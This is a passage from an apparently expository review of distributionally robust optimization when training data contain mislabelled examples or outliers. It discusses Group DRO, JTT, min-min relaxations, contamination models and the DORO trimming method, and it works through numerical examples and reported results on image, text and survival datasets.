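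One benchmark in the same study supports this reading. In a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, including in the test data, so the best worst-group accuracy one can expect is about 75%. Group DRO reaches 73.1%, compared with 3.4% for ERM. The colours follow the recorded labels, so about a quarter of the labels are wrong in every group, and even the smallest groups each have about a tenth of the data. Group DRO can evidently cope with many wrong labels if they are not concentrated in one small group.

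Methods that pick out individual mistakes can do much worse. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a model, repeats the examples it got wrong, and trains a second model on the enlarged dataset. In results that Jo and colleagues take from an earlier paper, JTT's worst-group accuracy on the waterbird data falls from 84.6% without label noise to 56.5% at 10% noise and 2.7% at 30%. A good model's predictions disagree with flipped labels, so JTT treats those examples as mistakes and repeats them many times in the second training set.

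### A case where high-loss examples still helped

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report a result that seems to be the opposite. They trained five networks at a time on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The first network learned only from the half of each batch with the highest loss, the fifth learned from the whole batch, and the others used shares in between. They then treated disagreement among the five networks as a sign that an image was unfamiliar.

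Wang, Faza and colleagues tested whether the networks disagreed more about unfamiliar images, such as photographs of house numbers, than about CIFAR-10 images. The score is the percentage of random pairs, one image of each kind, in which the unfamiliar image gets the higher uncertainty, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They compared their method with an ensemble trained in the ordinary way and, for the noisy data, with one that gave extra weight to randomly chosen images.

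| Wrong training labels | Highest-loss images | Random images | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | – | 93.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 88.7 | 87.4 |
| 20% | 88.9 | 83.8 | 83.7 |

Wrong labels hurt all three methods, but selecting high-loss images remained the best. Selecting images at random did worse, so the gain does not come merely from learning from fewer images at a time. With 20% wrong labels, the network trained on the highest-loss half of each batch was also more accurate on ordinary test images, at 85.4% compared with 83.8% for the network trained on whole batches. With 10% wrong labels, the two were almost equal.

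Wang, Faza and colleagues argue that the losses of mislabelled images vary erratically during training, while the losses of images from under-represented groups stay high, so mislabelled images never dominate the selection for long. Counting how many mislabelled images enter each selection would test this. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the COMPAS results, where randomly flipped labels did disrupt DRO.

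A simpler explanation is the size of the tail. With 20% wrong labels and α = 0.5, mislabelled images can make up at most ε/α = 40% of the selected half, so at least 60% have the right label. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong class has only about 4% of the weight. A network that only matched the proportions of labels in the tail would still choose the right class by a wide margin.

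By the same reasoning, if images look alike to the model, the correct label must remain the most common one in the tail, which sets a rough lower limit on α. With two classes, as in COMPAS, wrong labels must make up less than half of the tail, so 20% noise becomes a problem once α falls below 0.4. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, wrong labels can fill up to nine tenths of the tail, and the limit is about 0.22. Wang, Faza and colleagues never went below α = 0.5, because they expected very small selections to make training unstable. They also measured how well the networks recognise unfamiliar images, not worst-group accuracy, so their study gives little evidence that a small α would protect a rare group. Repeating it with α = 0.2 would show whether high-loss images are still an advantage when wrong labels can fill the tail.

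## Errors in the training data and shifts after training

A model can do badly in use because some of its training examples were wrong or because the population changed after training. Researchers call protection against either problem "robustness". The two kinds of protection conflict, because protecting against wrong examples lowers the weight of high-loss examples, while protecting against population changes raises it.

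### From the clean distribution to the test distribution

Li and colleagues place the possible errors on a chain:

clean distribution P₀ → contaminated distribution P_train → sample of N examples → test distribution P_test

P₀ is the distribution the training data would come from without contamination. Contamination changes P₀ into P_train, for instance when annotators mislabel some of the bird photographs. The N training photographs are a random sample from P_train, so their proportions differ slightly from it by chance. The model is then used on data from P_test, which may differ from P₀, for example because waterbirds on land have become more common.

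More data reduces only the sampling error. A thousand times as many photographs labelled by the same annotators would contain the same share of wrong labels, and would not show how the population will change. DRO can guard against both sampling error and population shifts, but Li and colleagues note that the two uses need different radii. The radius for sampling error should shrink as the sample grows, for instance in proportion to 1/√N, while a radius chosen for population shifts stays the same.

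### Why the order of events matters

Blanchet and colleagues argue that the right protection against an error depends on whether it happens before or after a statistician chooses the model θ. They describe each case as a game between the statistician and nature, which picks a distribution.

A population shift happens after the statistician has chosen a model. The test distribution may then be the one on which that model does worst, so the statistician should minimise the largest loss over the possible test distributions, which is the min-max problem of DRO.

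With contamination, nature has already moved. The statistician can study the data before choosing θ, and the data still contain information about P₀. If only a small share of examples is wrong, P₀ must lie fairly close to the training data. Blanchet and colleagues call the set of clean distributions that could lie behind the data the rectification set, R. They suggest choosing the model and the clean distribution together, so that they fit each other as well as possible:

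min over θ of min over Q ∈ R of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)].

This min-min problem is optimistic about the clean data, whereas DRO is pessimistic about the future.

The last step does not follow from the order of moves alone, because P₀ is still unknown after the statistician has seen the data, and a cautious statistician could take the worst case over R. Optimism also requires assuming that the model can fit the clean data well and the errors badly. Blanchet and colleagues present min-min as a natural strategy, and the theorem they cite for it includes an assumption of this kind. The theorem is about estimating a mean, and R contains only "resilient" distributions, whose mean hardly moves when any small share of the data is removed. With enough data, the error is then at most a constant times σε√log(1/ε), where σ measures the spread of the clean data. This dependence on ε is the best possible, and the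 bound holds however far away the outliers are. But a real group that makes up 1% of the data and lies 50 units from everyone else shifts the mean by 0.5, so a strict resilience condition would rule out a clean distribution that contains such a group.

### Two opposite answers from ten readings

Suppose we estimate the mean of ten readings, eight 0s and two 10s, by minimising squared error. ERM returns 2. The CVaR uncertainty set with α = 0.5 contains all reweightings that at most double the weight of any reading.

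The worst case doubles the share of 10s from 20% to 40%, and the estimate with the lowest worst-case loss is 4. The best case over the same set gives the 10s no weight, and the estimate is 0. Replacing the maximum with a minimum moves the estimate from above the ordinary mean to below it.

The table gives the excess risk in two situations. For squared error, this is the squared distance between the estimate and the correct mean. In the first situation, the 10s are typing errors, so the correct mean is 0. In the second, the 10s are real and their share doubles after training, so the correct mean is 4.

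| Method | Estimate | Excess risk if the 10s are errors | Excess risk if the 10s are real and double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-min | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ERM | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Min-max | 4 | 16 | 0 |

Each robust method is perfect in the situation it was designed for and does worse than ERM in the other.

The median of the ten readings is also 0, and Blanchet and colleagues describe a result by Jiang and Xie (2023) showing that the median is a min-min estimator too. The weights ωᵢ on the squared errors must satisfy Σ 1/ωᵢ = n², where n is the number of readings. Equal weights of 1/n meet this condition. The weights that minimise the objective are inversely proportional to each reading's distance from θ. Substituting them turns the objective into the square of the average absolute error, which the median minimises.

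### Rockafellian relaxation

Rockafellian relaxation is a general way to build min-min methods, named after R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, the mathematician who co-authored the CVaR formula. The original problem is to minimise φ(x), where the inputs may be corrupted. A Rockafellian is a function f(u, x) of the decision x and an alteration u to the problem, with f(0, x) = φ(x), so u = 0 gives the original problem. The relaxation minimises f over x and u together. Every problem has infinitely many Rockafellians (*Risk-averse optimization under distributional uncertainty with Rockafellian relaxation*, 2026), so the user has to decide which alterations to allow and how heavily to penalise them.

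*Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* (Royset, Chen and Eckstrand, 2022) gives an example that shows why this can help. In concrete terms, a firm divides its parcels between route A, which never causes a delay, and route B, which always causes a delay of half an hour. The best choice is to send everything by route A. But one record in 1,000 wrongly gives route A a delay of 1,000 hours. This raises the average recorded delay on route A to an hour, so the firm sends everything by route B. A rarer error leads to the same decision if it is proportionally larger, for example one record in a million with a delay of a million hours.

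DRO would give the bad record more weight and make route A look even worse. Royset and colleagues call worst-case methods futile here, because the error has already pushed the estimated cost too high. A relaxation that lets the firm discard one record in 1,000 at a small penalty restores x = 1. But optimistic methods don't help against errors that make a cost look too low. If a false record gave route B a large negative delay, a min-min method would keep that record.

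Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, turn the idea into a training method. They minimise

Σ pᵢℓᵢ(θ) + γ × TV(p, equal weights)

over the model θ and the example weights pᵢ. TV is the total variation distance, here the share of weight that has to move to turn equal weights into p, and γ is the price of moving it. Shifting one example's weight of 1/N to the example with the lowest loss saves (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min)/N and costs γ/N. The method therefore gives zero weight to every example whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than γ. The freed weight goes to the examples with the lowest loss.

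The earlier training set of 1,000 examples has losses of 0.2 for the majority, 1 for the minority and 5 for the mislabelled examples. With γ = 2, the mislabelled examples drop out and the minority keeps its 10% of the weight. With γ = 0.5, the minority drops out too. The pessimistic version of the problem, which maximises over p and subtracts the penalty, would put all the weight on the 20 mislabelled examples for either value of γ.

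Chen and colleagues alternate between training the network and updating the weights. On CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, this raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 88.5% with the usual classification loss. In that experiment, they set the assumed share of wrong labels to the true share. With a squared-error loss, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 90.0%, and it still reached 89.4% when they overstated the share by five percentage points.

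They also combined pessimism about pixels with optimism about labels in one method. On handwritten digits, they altered the pixels of each training image to raise its loss, as in adversarial training, while the reweighting discarded examples with high losses. With 20% of labels wrong, the combined method had 96% accuracy on unaltered test images, compared with 58% for adversarial training alone. On the most heavily altered test images, the combined method did worse, with 83% accuracy compared with 88%.

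By the end of training, 9,286 of the 9,600 mislabelled digits and 1,151 (3%) of the 38,400 correctly labelled ones had lost at least three quarters of their weight. This would be a serious loss if most of those correctly labelled digits came from one rare group.

### What can go wrong with the data

How much a statistician can recover depends on the kind of contamination. Three models are standard, and each limits it to a share ε.

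| Model | What can change | Faults it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | Each example comes from P₀ with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution H with probability ε | Spam in a survey; a sensor that fails at random; random label flips |
| Total variation contamination | P_train differs from P₀ in where up to ε of the probability lies | Missing records from one kind of user; annotators who mislabel one kind of image |
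| Strong contamination | An adversary inspects the N clean examples and replaces up to εN of them | Deliberate poisoning by someone with access to the dataset |

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the mixture in 1964. In symbols it is

P_train = (1 − ε)P₀ + εH.

Huber contamination adds bad examples without selectively removing good ones. With ε = 0.02, correct examples from a group that makes up 1% of the clean distribution still make up at least 0.98% of P_train. Total variation contamination with the same ε can erase the group or mislabel all its members, in which case no method could learn from the data alone how to treat the group.

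Under strong contamination, an adversary can also choose its changes after seeing the sample. In the waterbird data, it could remove every waterbird on land by replacing 1.2% of the training images. Li and colleagues use the strong contamination model because it also covers total variation contamination, so a guarantee under this model applies to both.

All three models limit how many examples are wrong but not how wrong they are. Rounding every reading to the nearest whole number would count as contaminating almost all the data, even though no reading moves by more than 0.5. Blanchet and colleagues note that researchers use the Wasserstein distance for small errors of this kind.

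### Two sanity checks

Many datasets suffer from both problems. The aim is then to find the model with the lowest worst-case loss over distributions near P₀, using a sample in which a share ε of the examples is wrong. Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any method that tries to do this:

- With no shift (ρ = 0), it should reduce to ordinary robust estimation from contaminated data.
- With no outliers (ε = 0), it should reduce to ordinary DRO.

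Ordinary DRO fails the no-shift check because at ρ = 0 it reduces to ERM, which has no protection against outliers. Chen and colleagues' reweighting method fails the no-outlier check because it does not account for a change in the population.

Enlarging the uncertainty set until it contains the clean distribution can give a worse estimate than ERM. In the example of ten readings, let the set contain all distributions on values from 0 to 10 within a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data. If the 10s are errors, the clean distribution has only 0s, and it belongs to the set. But in the worst case, another 20% of the probability moves from 0 to 10, so the estimate is 4, even though there is no shift. The worst-case loss of 24 is a valid upper limit on this estimate's loss on clean data, which is 16, but ERM's loss on the same data is only 4.

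Li and colleagues prove in general that, with no shift, the worst-case loss over such a ball is (1 − ε) times the average loss over the worst 1 − ε fraction of the data, plus ε times the largest possible loss. They use this to argue that one outlier-robust Wasserstein method fails the no-shift check.

Passing both checks is not enough, because they cover only the cases where one problem is absent. Suppose one of the two 10s is an error and the other is real, and the share of 10s may double. Without the error, the data contain eight 0s and one 10. Doubling the share of 10s to 2/9 gives an estimate of about 2.2, well away from both 0 and 4. DORO is designed to give this kind of answer by trimming the highest losses first and then taking the worst case over the rest.

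### Outliers that come back

Blanchet and colleagues define contamination as a fault that affects the training data but not the test distribution. Some faults affect both. Suppose that 2% of hospital scanners produce blurred images, both during data collection and afterwards. If doctors need diagnoses from blurred images, these belong to the distribution on which the model should do well, so they are not outliers and discarding them would be a mistake. If the faulty scanners produce blank images instead, no model can diagnose them, so it makes sense to discard them in training and reject them in use.

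The same applies to the ten readings. If the 10s come from a recurring fault, still make up 20% of the readings after training, and matter to the user, the correct estimate is the ordinary mean, 2, so neither optimism nor pessimism improves on ERM. The choice of method depends on whether the user needs good predictions for examples of this kind, and the timing of the fault is only a rough guide to that.

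Wrong labels are also a hard case when the same annotators label the training and test data, because their systematic errors appear in both. A model that ignores these errors can then score worse on the test data than one that imitates them, even though the first model is more useful to patients, whose illnesses do not depend on the labels.

Li and colleagues apply the distinction to the outlier-robust Wasserstein sets of Nietert and colleagues. They argue that these sets suit cases where the training data are clean and outliers appear after training. Nietert and colleagues also intended the sets for contaminated training data.

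### When the noise process is known

Some errors made before training can be corrected without optimism. Suppose a survey protects privacy by flipping each yes-or-no answer with a probability of 20%, and 38% of the recorded answers are "yes". If the true share is p, the recorded share should be 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so p is about 30%. The analyst can work this out without knowing which answers were flipped. An analyst who knew only that up to 20% of the answers might be wrong could conclude only that the true share lies between 18% and 58%.

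*Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (Hsieh and Gan, 2025) applies this idea to Wasserstein DRO. The paper models each observation as a true value plus random noise from a known distribution. The uncertainty set contains every clean distribution that, after the noise is added, lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of the noisy data.

Suppose the true value is always 0 and the noise is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so half the observations are −1 and half are +1. The clean distribution is at a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the data. An ordinary ball needs a radius of at least 1 to contain it, and a ball that large also contains distributions with a mean of −1. The pulled-back set contains the clean distribution at any radius, because adding the noise to a constant 0 reproduces the data exactly. With a radius of 0.1, it contains no distribution with a mean below −0.1.

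Hsieh and Gan prove that, under mild conditions on the noise, their solution approaches the best decision for the clean distribution as the sample grows and the radius shrinks. Ordinary DRO on the same data treats the noise as part of the population. Their problem maximises utility instead of minimising a loss, and they prove that when the noise averages zero, the worst-case utility is at least as high as under ordinary DRO with the same radius. If the known noise instead has a bias of at most δ, the worst-case utility can be lower than under ordinary DRO by at most λδ, where λ is the rate at which ordinary DRO's worst-case utility falls as the radius grows.

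A higher worst-case utility does not by itself mean a better decision, since the two methods take the worst case over different sets. The numerical example is also a weak test, because Hsieh and Gan assumed noise of at most 0.01 in either direction on data scaled to the range 0 to 1.

The method can use a worst case even though the errors here come before the decision, because the known noise process already supplies the correction. The worst case then has to cover mainly sampling error. Without a known noise process, min-min methods rely on the assumption that clean examples are the ones that fit well. Analysts often know the noise process when noise is added deliberately for privacy, and sometimes when it comes from a calibrated instrument, but rarely when photographs are mislabelled.

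## Trimming before taking the worst case

When the noise process is unknown, a method needs some assumption about which training examples are wrong. DORO, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, assumes that the errors are among the examples with the highest losses. It optimistically discards a fraction ε of the training data, starting with the highest losses, and then takes the worst case over the rest to guard against unfavourable future data.

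### The DORO risk

Suppose the training distribution is a Huber mixture with a share ε of outliers. Many distributions P′ could then be its clean part, namely all those for which

P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εH

holds for some distribution H. DORO takes the ordinary DRO risk of each candidate and keeps the lowest:

R(θ) = inf over P′ of sup over Q ∈ U(P′) of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)].

U(P′) is the uncertainty set around P′, such as the CVaR set with tail fraction α. Training then minimises R(θ) over θ.

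With N training examples, a candidate is a set of weights that add up to one, none above 1/((1 − ε)N). The candidate with the lowest risk can be found without a search, by giving this maximum weight to the examples with the lowest losses until the total reaches one. The share ε of examples with the highest losses then gets no weight.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, prove this for CVaR. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the CVaR of a candidate with weights p′ᵢ is the minimum over η of

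η + Σ p′ᵢ(ℓᵢ − η)₊ / α.

DORO minimises over the weights as well as η, so we can fix η at its best value and consider only the weights. Each weight multiplies the example's excess loss over η, which never falls as the loss rises. Moving weight from a high-loss example to a low-loss one therefore never raises the weighted sum, and repeating this gives the trimmed data. A similar result holds for f-divergence balls in general, because the trimmed data have the lowest possible loss at every percentile and the worst case over such a ball cannot rise when losses fall.

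In the earlier training set of 1,000 examples, DORO with ε = 0.02 drops exactly the 20 mislabelled examples, which each have a loss of 5. With α = 0.1, the tail of the remaining 980 contains 98 examples, all from the minority and each with a loss of 1.

| Objective | Weighted loss, untrimmed | Weighted loss, trimmed | Minority's share, untrimmed | Minority's share, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
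| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| χ², radius 4.5 | 2.48 | 1.00 | 37% | 100% |
| Weights proportional to exp(loss) | 3.55 | 0.36 | 6% | 20% |

Trimming helps most with the objectives that outliers had distorted most. Exponential weights had reduced the minority's share to below the 10% it has under ERM, but after trimming they double that share.

In the example of ten readings with one false 10 and one real 10, DORO with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5 drops one of the 10s and doubles the weight of the other. The estimate is 2.2, the same as if someone had removed the false 10 by hand.

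Both examples assume that the outliers have the highest losses and that the user knows how many there are. Even then, the DORO risk gives a weaker guarantee than CVaR. If a share ε of the training data are outliers, the clean distribution is one of the candidates. DORO takes the lowest risk among the candidates, so its value is at most the worst-case loss on clean data. Suppose the 20 examples with a loss of 5 are correctly labelled and belong to the minority. The minority's average loss is then 1.67. CVaR is 1.8, which is still above this loss, but the DORO risk is only 1.0. Zhai and colleagues bound the gap with a theorem that assumes the tail of the clean losses is not too heavy.

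### One training step

Zhai and colleagues trim within each batch. One step of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses under the current model.
2. Sort the losses and drop the εn highest, rounding εn down to a whole number.
3. Find the threshold η that minimises the DRO formula on the remaining losses. For CVaR the formula is η plus the average excess over η divided by α. For χ² it is η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(average squared excess). Both are convex in η, so a one-dimensional search is enough.
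4. Hold η fixed and change the model parameters by one gradient step that reduces the same formula.

A dropped example has no effect on the current step, but it stays in the dataset and may count the next time it is drawn if the model fits it better by then. Trimming adds little computation to ordinary DRO beyond a sort. The batch needs at least 1/ε examples for any to be dropped. With n = 32 and ε = 0.01, εn = 0.32 rounds down to zero, so the algorithm is ordinary DRO.

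Trimming in batches is less exact than trimming the whole dataset. With 2% outliers and ε = 0.02, DORO always drops two examples from a batch of 100, but about 32% of batches contain three or more outliers. The worst-case objective still over-weights each outlier that remains, giving it about 10% of the weight in a tail of 9.8 examples. Averaged over batches, the outliers' share of the weight falls from 20% to about 5%. In the 40% of batches with fewer than two outliers, DORO drops one or two minority examples instead. Setting ε to 0.05 would reduce the outliers' average share to about 0.2%, but DORO would then drop three good examples from a typical batch.

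### The 2021 results

Zhai and colleagues compared ERM, two kinds of DRO and the DORO version of each on three datasets. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a standard image network of the time on the CelebA photographs, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. None of the methods used group labels in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the worst group.

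| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 95.0 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 92.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 82.8 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 89.1 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 90.5 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| χ² | 67.9 | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 83.9 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 90.1 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
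| χ²-DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 82.2 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 90.1 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

The best evidence for trimming is the CVaR comparison on CelebA. CVaR alone raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by 12. Adding trimming raised worst-group accuracy by almost six more points and brought average accuracy back to within about two points of ERM's. That recovery would be hard to explain if the discarded images had been useful. With χ² on the same images, however, trimming raised worst-group accuracy by half a point and slightly lowered the average.

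Elsewhere the gains are smaller. On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO is 3.4 points above ERM in the worst group, but the intervals overlap. On COMPAS, the better version of DORO beats ERM by less than half a point. DRO had done worse than ERM there, so trimming mostly made up for what DRO had lost.

Trimming also made training more stable, though still less stable than ERM. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues measured the standard deviation of test accuracy across epochs (passes through the training data). For the worst group, it was 21.5 points under CVaR, 16.8 under CVaR-DORO and 8.6 under ERM. For average accuracy, the figures were 11.5, 4.0 and 0.7.

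With swings that large, the results depend heavily on when training stops. Zhai and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. This treats all five methods alike, but the table therefore shows what DORO can reach when group labels are used to choose the stopping point. DORO was designed for users who have no group labels at all, and they could easily stop training at a bad point.

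### Getting stuck on the wrong examples

Li and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the algorithm finds the model with the lowest DORO risk. It has no bound on its error or running time, and they consider it unclear whether any algorithm could provably get close to the minimum, let alone quickly. They also find the assumptions behind Zhai and colleagues' theorems unconventional. The DORO objective passes the previous section's sanity check, because with no population shift it becomes the average loss over the trimmed data, a familiar robust estimator. However, the theorems' guarantees fail the check because they do not reduce to the classical guarantees for learning from contaminated data when there is no shift.

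DORO's objective is hard to minimise because it is not convex, even when the loss is. With a convex loss, the CVaR is a convex function of θ for any fixed choice of which examples to keep. But at each θ, DORO takes the smallest of these functions over all choices, and the resulting function can have several local minima.

The regression example from earlier, with a tenth of the points on a line of slope −20, has two local minima. Suppose ε = 0.1 and there is no shift, so α = 1. At a slope of 1 the clean points fit perfectly and DORO drops all the outliers, so the risk is zero. At a slope of −20 the outliers fit perfectly and the highest losses belong to clean points, so DORO drops a ninth of the clean points and keeps every outlier. The risk there is about 12, far above the minimum, but a small change of slope in either direction increases it because the outliers' inputs are so large. Gradient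 descent reaches the correct slope of 1 if it starts at 0, but if it starts from the ERM solution, it stays at −20.

A neural network starts from random parameters, so it is unlikely to begin at such a point. Early trimming carries a related risk, though. At the start of training, a high loss on an example mainly means that the network has not yet learned it. Networks tend to learn the common pattern first, and in the waterbird photographs that pattern is the background. The 56 waterbirds on land, 1.2% of the training images, then have some of the highest losses, and trimming with ε = 0.02 can drop all of them. A dropped image contributes no gradient, so its loss can fall only if the network learns something relevant from other images. Otherwise the same images are dropped again in each later epoch, even though the network could have learned them.

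One could wait a few epochs before trimming, but not too long, because trimming cannot catch wrong labels that the network has already memorised.

### Deleting examples and retraining

In their COMPAS experiment, Zhai and colleagues trimmed differently, deleting high-loss cases over five rounds of ERM training before they turned to DRO. This iterative trimming has some advantages over DORO. It ranks examples with a fully trained model, while DORO uses one that is still training. It also ranks the whole dataset at once, so the number of outliers in a batch does not matter. The deletions are easy to inspect because they form a fixed list that someone could compare with the original records.

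Trimming first takes more computation, with six training runs instead of one in the COMPAS case, and deleted examples are never restored. A more serious problem is that the examples are ranked using an ERM model, so members of small groups that the model fits poorly are among the first deleted. DORO ranks examples by their losses under a model that is already being trained for the worst case. If that training works, the losses of a learnable minority fall while those of random errors stay high.

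In the regression example, iterative trimming always fails, whereas DORO succeeds from a good starting point. The ERM line passes through all the outliers, so the first round of trimming deletes only clean points and raises the outliers' share of the data from 10% to 11%. The next ERM fit has the same slope of −20, and each further round raises the outliers' share again.

### Bad examples and altered inputs

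DORO's second stage reweights examples, so it protects against changes in group proportions. Users may also expect the inputs themselves to change, as when a camera mounted at an angle slightly rotates every photograph. *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Huang, Lei and Shi, 2026) keeps the order of DORO's two stages but changes the second. Its nested DRO first uses a statistical criterion to reduce the influence of suspicious examples, then guards against geometric changes to the inputs, starting from the reweighted data.

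The separation matters because a rotated photograph with the right label and an upright one with the wrong label can have the same loss, and a method with a single uncertainty set has to treat them alike. Huang and colleagues report that their method keeps more of the hard but valid examples and did better than several robust baselines on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10 images with mixed corruptions. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally large, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the first stage would avoid trimming a rare group.

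### When a patient's loss depends on other patients

Sorting and dropping works because the total loss is a sum with one term per example. In survival analysis, which predicts how long patients live, the most common loss does not have this form. The Cox model gives each patient a risk score. At each death, it compares the score of the patient who died with the scores of everyone still under observation at that moment, who make up the risk set. The patient's loss is

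log(sum of exp(score) over the risk set) − own score,

so it is low if the model gave the highest score to the patient who died. Patients who leave the study alive are called censored. They have no loss of their own, but they appear in the risk sets of others until they leave.

In a hypothetical example of this problem, Ann dies first, Ben second and Cleo last. Their values of exp(score) are 1, 1 and 4, so the model assigns Cleo four times the hazard of each of the others, yet she outlives them. Ann's loss is log(6/1) = 1.79, Ben's is log(5/1) = 1.61, and Cleo's is zero because nobody else is left in her risk set. Trimming the highest loss would remove Ann and leave a total loss of 1.61, whereas removing Cleo would leave only 0.69. Cleo contradicts the model but has the lowest loss, so sorting by loss would not identify her as the outlier.

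Kim and colleagues therefore keep DORO's objective but give up sorting. They use two sets of weights. The weights q′ describe the data after cleaning, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)N). The weights q describe the worst case, and no qᵢ may exceed q′ᵢ/α. Lowering q′ᵢ thus lowers the cap on how much the worst case can emphasise patient i. Each round of the algorithm has three parts:

- It raises the q of patients whose extra weight would increase the total loss, including its effect on other patients' risk sets, up to their caps.
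- It looks at the patients who have reached their caps and estimates how much the loss would still rise if the cap were looser. Where this rise is largest, it lowers q′ most.
- It changes the model parameters by one gradient step under the weights q.

If the losses are additive, the rise in the second part is the example's excess loss over the threshold η, divided by α. The method then has the same optimal weights as CVaR-DORO.

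Kim and colleagues also prove that a version of this algorithm converges, which partly answers Li and colleagues' objection. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the exact worst case before every update of q′, that it starts close enough to a solution, and that the objective curves upwards there. In their experiments, they take only a single step towards the worst case before each update, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also guarantees only a local minimum, so the algorithm could still converge to the wrong one, as in the regression example.

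### Tests on simulated patients

The main simulation has 3,000 training patients, of whom 90% belong to a majority, 8% to a minority and 2% are outliers. Each patient has two measurements. In the majority, the risk of death rises with both. In the minority, it rises with the first and falls with the second, and among the outliers it falls steeply with both. The 5,000 test patients include no outliers, and 20% of them belong to the minority.

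Kim and colleagues score the models by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, where a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The standard Cox model scored about 0.55 on the worse of the two groups. A χ² version of DRO swung widely during training, and so did the new method with α = 0.1 and ε = 0. Raising ε to 0.05 made training stable and brought the worse group's score to nearly 0.70. This is a cleaner test of trimming than the COMPAS experiment, because the simulation determines who the outliers are and only ε changes between the two runs.

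The benefit is much less certain in a harder simulation with ten measurements per patient and half the patients censored. The table gives the average C-index over ten runs, again with 2% outliers.

| Method | Overall, 500 patients | Worst group, 500 patients | Overall, 1,000 patients | Worst group, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox | 0.787 | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.449 |
| Coupled method, ε = 0 | 0.599 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.441 |
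| ε = 0.01 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.716 | 0.522 |
| ε = 0.02 | 0.737 | 0.522 | 0.746 | 0.455 |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.764 | 0.458 | 0.774 | 0.460 |

Trimming clearly fixes the overall ranking. For the worst group, the best value of ε differs between the two sample sizes, and even the best result is barely better than guessing. With ε = 0.05, the setting that worked in the simpler simulation, the method behaves almost like the standard Cox model and performs just as poorly on the minority.

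### Tests on two medical datasets

METABRIC contains 1,793 breast cancer patients, whom Kim and colleagues divided into four groups by age and by whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors. FLC contains 7,874 residents of a county in Minnesota, divided by age and sex. To create outliers, Kim and colleagues took the training patients with the highest predicted risk and replaced their survival times with times drawn as if their risk were low. They did this to 2% of patients for linear models and 5% for small neural networks, and also tested other rates.

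They chose the settings of the robust methods without group labels, using the average of the highest 10% of validation losses. This is closer to real use than the selection in the DORO study, but the validation data contained none of the artificial outliers. In practice, validation data would probably come from the same contaminated source as the training data, and outliers could then dominate the losses used to compare the settings.

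The table shows the C-index of the worst group, averaged over ten runs. Robust-Cox is an older method that protects against outliers but not population shifts. Kim and colleagues did not run it on the clean data.

| Data and model | Outliers | Standard Cox | Robust-Cox | χ² DRO | Coupled method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, linear | None | 0.575 | – | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| METABRIC, linear | 2% | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.613 |
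| METABRIC, neural | None | 0.584 | – | 0.574 | 0.575 |
| METABRIC, neural | 2% | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.559 | 0.571 |
| METABRIC, neural | 5% | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| FLC, linear | None | 0.629 | – | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| FLC, linear | 2% | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| FLC, neural | None | 0.608 | – | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| FLC, neural | 5% | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.624 | 0.630 |

On METABRIC, the outliers barely affect the coupled method, while the standard linear model loses seven points. In the linear case, the coupled method leads χ² DRO by 0.039 with outliers and by 0.024 without them, so more than half of its lead does not come from the artificial outliers. That part may come from errors in the original data, but the two methods were also set up differently. The coupled method penalised the model's coefficients, which χ² DRO did not, and it was tuned over 15 combinations of settings instead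 of four.

On FLC, the coupled method and χ² DRO differ by at most 0.006 in the contaminated rows, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.035 between runs. A different kind of contamination produced a larger gap. When Kim and colleagues added false copies of patients who had died early, with survival times moved close to the median, the worst group's C-index in linear models was 0.644 for the coupled method, 0.618 for standard Cox and 0.579 for χ² DRO.

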